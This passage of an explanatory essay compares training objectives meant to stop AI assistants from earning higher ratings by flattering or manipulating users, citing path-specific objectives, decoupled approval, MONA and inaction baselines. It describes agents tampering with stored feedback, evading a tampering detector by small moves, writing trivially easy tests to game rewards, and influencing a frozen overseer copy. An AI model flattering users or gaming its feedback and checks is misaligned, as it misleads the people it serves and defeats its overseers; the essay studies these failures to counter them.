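Maya's conversation shows what this removes. As before, her rating starts at 6 and rises by 3 if she is elated. Suppose that, whatever her mood, she also adds half a point for a compliment and subtracts half a point if the assistant skips the risks. The flattering message compliments her and skips the risks, so these two adjustments cancel out. The default is the candid message, after which she is elated with probability 0.1.

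| Message | Chance of elation | Expected rating | Path-specific objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: candid | 0.1 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| C: candid, with an idle compliment | 0.5 | 8.0 | 6.8 |
| B: flattery | 0.8 | 8.4 | 6.3 |

For C, the objective is 6 + 0.1 × 3 + 0.5 = 6.8. This still includes the half point from Maya's existing taste but leaves out the 1.2 points that came from elating her, so flattery no longer has any advantage. The objective would still reward flattery if she had arrived with a strong taste for it.

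With these numbers, a different default would raise or lower all three scores equally. But if elation made Maya overlook missing risks, the default would affect the ranking. Flattery would lose few points for skipping the risks if the developer used the elated mood that flattery produces as the default. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to use the state that a trustworthy policy would have led to, which requires a good simulation. Without one, they suggest using a rule for how the state tends to evolve by itself, or keeping the state at its initial value.

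The assistant can still respond to a mood that it isn't rewarded for producing. In the paper's example of the person blocking a short path, the program doesn't push the person into the river, but it does use the path if the person is already in the water. Similarly, if Maya arrived upset, an assistant could comfort her without having any incentive to upset her first.

In practice, nobody can send Maya flattery and observe how she would have rated it in the mood that candour would have produced. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments can't identify such effects beyond a single time step without further assumptions, so the developer needs a simulator or a model of the person. In their simulated recommender, this objective slowed the drift in preferences but didn't stop it. The three ways of choosing a default worked about equally well and added less than 15% to training time.

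### Rating a message she didn't receive

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes a method that doesn't need a model of the person. At each step, the policy draws two actions independently from the same distribution. The system carries out one and asks the supervisor how much she approves of the other. Training then uses her answer to make the action she was asked about more or less likely.

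Suppose the assistant independently draws two messages for Maya, each equally likely to be candour or flattery. It sends her one and asks her to rate the other, which may be the same message. Her chance of elation is 0.1 after candour and 0.8 after flattery, so it averages 0.45 whichever message she rates. Elation adds 3 points to her rating, so her mood adds an average of 0.45 × 3 = 1.35 points to both messages. Under ordinary training, where she rates the message she was sent, her mood would add an average of 0.3 points to candour and 2.4 to flattery.

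A bonus that is the same on average for every question doesn't change which action training favours. If k is the action in question, δ(k) the person's true approval and c the distortion, the expected update is

E[(δ(k) + c) ∇log π(k)] = E[δ(k) ∇log π(k)] + E[c] E[∇log π(k)].

Here ∇log π(k) is the direction that makes k more likely. Its average is zero because the probabilities of all actions must add up to 1, so the last term disappears.

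Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. Movable blocks store the agent's feedback, so the agent can raise the feedback by pushing the blocks. The team used two learning algorithms, and software supplied the approval.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
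| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Ordinary reward that the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from replacing ordinary rewards with approval of one action at a time. Asking for approval of a separate action reduced tampering further, in one case to the level of an agent that had nothing to gain from tampering. A penalty based on a tampering detector didn't help, because the agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time.

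The cancellation works only if the distortion is the same for every question. A good mood might distort every answer about equally, but a new belief doesn't. Once flattery has convinced Maya that her plan is sound, she will approve more of praise and less of criticism. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption excludes many realistic distortions. A conversation adds another problem, because Maya has to read a message to rate it, and a flattering message can elate her even if it is labelled hypothetical.

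### Approval without later rewards

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, address plans that unfold over several steps. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Shortening the horizon alone removes credit for later rewards, but it also stops the policy from learning useful preparation. MONA restores some of this foresight by having an overseer predict how useful each action will be. In state s, the policy learns to choose the action a that maximises

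r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a),

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's approval of the action's likely effects. The overseer must not base the approval on what actually happened afterwards.

An assistant trained this way gets no credit for cheering Maya up now so that she rates its next five messages more generously. It could still get credit for asking about her budget if the overseer expects the answer to improve the advice.

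In one experiment, a language model wrote test cases for a programming task and then wrote a program that had to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write correct but very easy tests, which let poor programs earn high rewards. MONA used the same rewards for each step, but gave the test-writing step no credit for the reward that the program earned later. The model trained with MONA earned lower rewards but wrote better programs, as the researchers found by running tests that the model hadn't written.

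Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA removes the instrumental control incentive on later states and rewards but leaves one on the current approval. If Maya is the overseer, the policy can still gain by sending a single flattering message that elates her before she answers. To prevent this, the approval would have to come from someone whom the message doesn't influence.

The MONA team also disagrees with Liang and colleagues about hindsight. In a test involving loan applications, the team based approval of a first step on how a frozen copy of the model finished the task. The policy learned to influence the frozen copy, and the unwanted behaviour returned. An assistant might influence a simulated customer in a similar way, because her purchase depends on what the assistant says even when the forecast of the purchase's consequences doesn't. The MONA team therefore prefers an overseer's predictions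 and would address flattery separately, by supervising single messages better. But Liang and colleagues' results show that people's predictions can be badly wrong when the assistant supplies the facts.

Relying on predictions also discourages good plans when the overseer doesn't recognise them as good. The MONA team's example is a move in the board game Go, played by the program AlphaGo, that top players first took for a blunder. A tutor that leaves a student to struggle for ten minutes could lose approval for the same reason. The team wrote in 2025 that MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time and that they intended it for much more capable ones.

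### Comparing with doing nothing

All these methods depend on somebody's standard, and the person's standard may change over time. Carroll and colleagues consider three objectives that use inaction as a reference point. As before, r_t(θ) is the score that a person in mental state θ would give step t, and π_noop is the policy that does nothing.

| Objective | What the policy must do |
|---|---|
| Natural-shift reward | Maximise Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ given π_noop) r_t(θ) |
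| Constrained real-time reward | Maximise Σ r_t(θₜ) without changing the probabilities of the person's mental states from what they would be under π_noop |
| ParetoUD | Do at least as well as π_noop by the standard of every mental state the person could reach, and choose a policy that no other such policy improves on for one state without being worse for another |

Natural-shift reward scores each step by the states the person would probably have been in without the assistant. This allows for ordinary changes of mind and protects Bob if he starts in his natural state. But it gives no credit for improving the person's judgement beyond its natural course, and it can still reward changing the person. Without the assistant, Derek would go on wanting to be a poet, so the objective favours pushing him into a life he will dislike.

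Constrained real-time reward prohibits any influence on the person. In most of the examples Carroll and colleagues examine, the only optimal policy is then to do nothing. Applied strictly, the constraint could prevent the assistant from telling the woman her monthly loan payment, because she would then know something she wouldn't have known if the assistant had stayed silent.

ParetoUD (UD stands for "unambiguous desirability") permits influence if every reachable version of the person would rate the policy at least as highly as inaction. The loan payment might pass, since she could find it useful whether she was doubtful or elated. An honest warning might fail, because her elated self might prefer silence. Bob's natural self objects to conspiracy content, so the assistant must leave him alone. It also can't nudge Diana off her sofa, because her tired self objects. Carroll and colleagues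 say that if no action passes, developers should consider whether to build the system at all.

### Tutors and therapists

Diana's case shows a problem with treating all influence as suspect. People use a tutor or a therapist because they want to change. Suppose a tutoring program earns 10 points if a student solves the next problem alone, and a clear explanation raises her chance of doing so from 0.3 to 0.8. The explanation raises the expected reward from 3 to 8. If a path-specific objective holds her understanding at the level it would have had without the explanation, the expected reward is 3 whether or not the program explains, so the program gets no credit for teaching her.

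The developer can avoid this by marking only some mental states as delicate. In their recommender, the 2022 team marked users' preferences but not their loyalty to the service, because they considered it acceptable to earn loyalty through good recommendations. A tutoring company could reward understanding, measured by a test with a fixed answer key, and exclude mood. This works less well for therapy, where the person often wants help with her mood and beliefs. Relief after facing a fear and relief after being told to avoid it may look the same in a rating.

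Outside standards can also override the person's wishes. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Alice has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. The assistant would refuse if it were judged by her first request, but would order the meal if it were judged by her present wishes. An annotator with a guideline about healthy eating would also favour refusing, but on the developer's authority rather than Alice's.

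### The dispute over participants' ratings

The main argument for keeping participants' ratings is that participants know best what the help was worth. Han and colleagues at Meta favour keeping them, as do Svikhnushina and Pu, though for evaluation rather than training. Liang and colleagues also aim to serve the user's own preferences, but would ask for the judgement after the consequences are visible.

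Developers can't reliably say which changes in a person are good, which is a reason to remove these ratings, or at least the credit for raising them through the person's mental state. Farquhar and colleagues took this view in 2022, and Kenton and colleagues had already suggested a separate evaluator. Nie and colleagues at Meta also relied mainly on annotators, but for the more practical reason that a policy could game models of user feedback.

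The disagreement is partly about which mistake is worse. A developer who uses participants' ratings may reward an assistant for persuading someone to approve of bad advice, but leaving those ratings out may train the assistant to ignore what the person reasonably wants, or fail to reward it for helping them change. Carroll and colleagues don't think a better formula will remove the need to choose between these risks. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people often help one another acceptably without a theory of which of a person's changing preferences should count.
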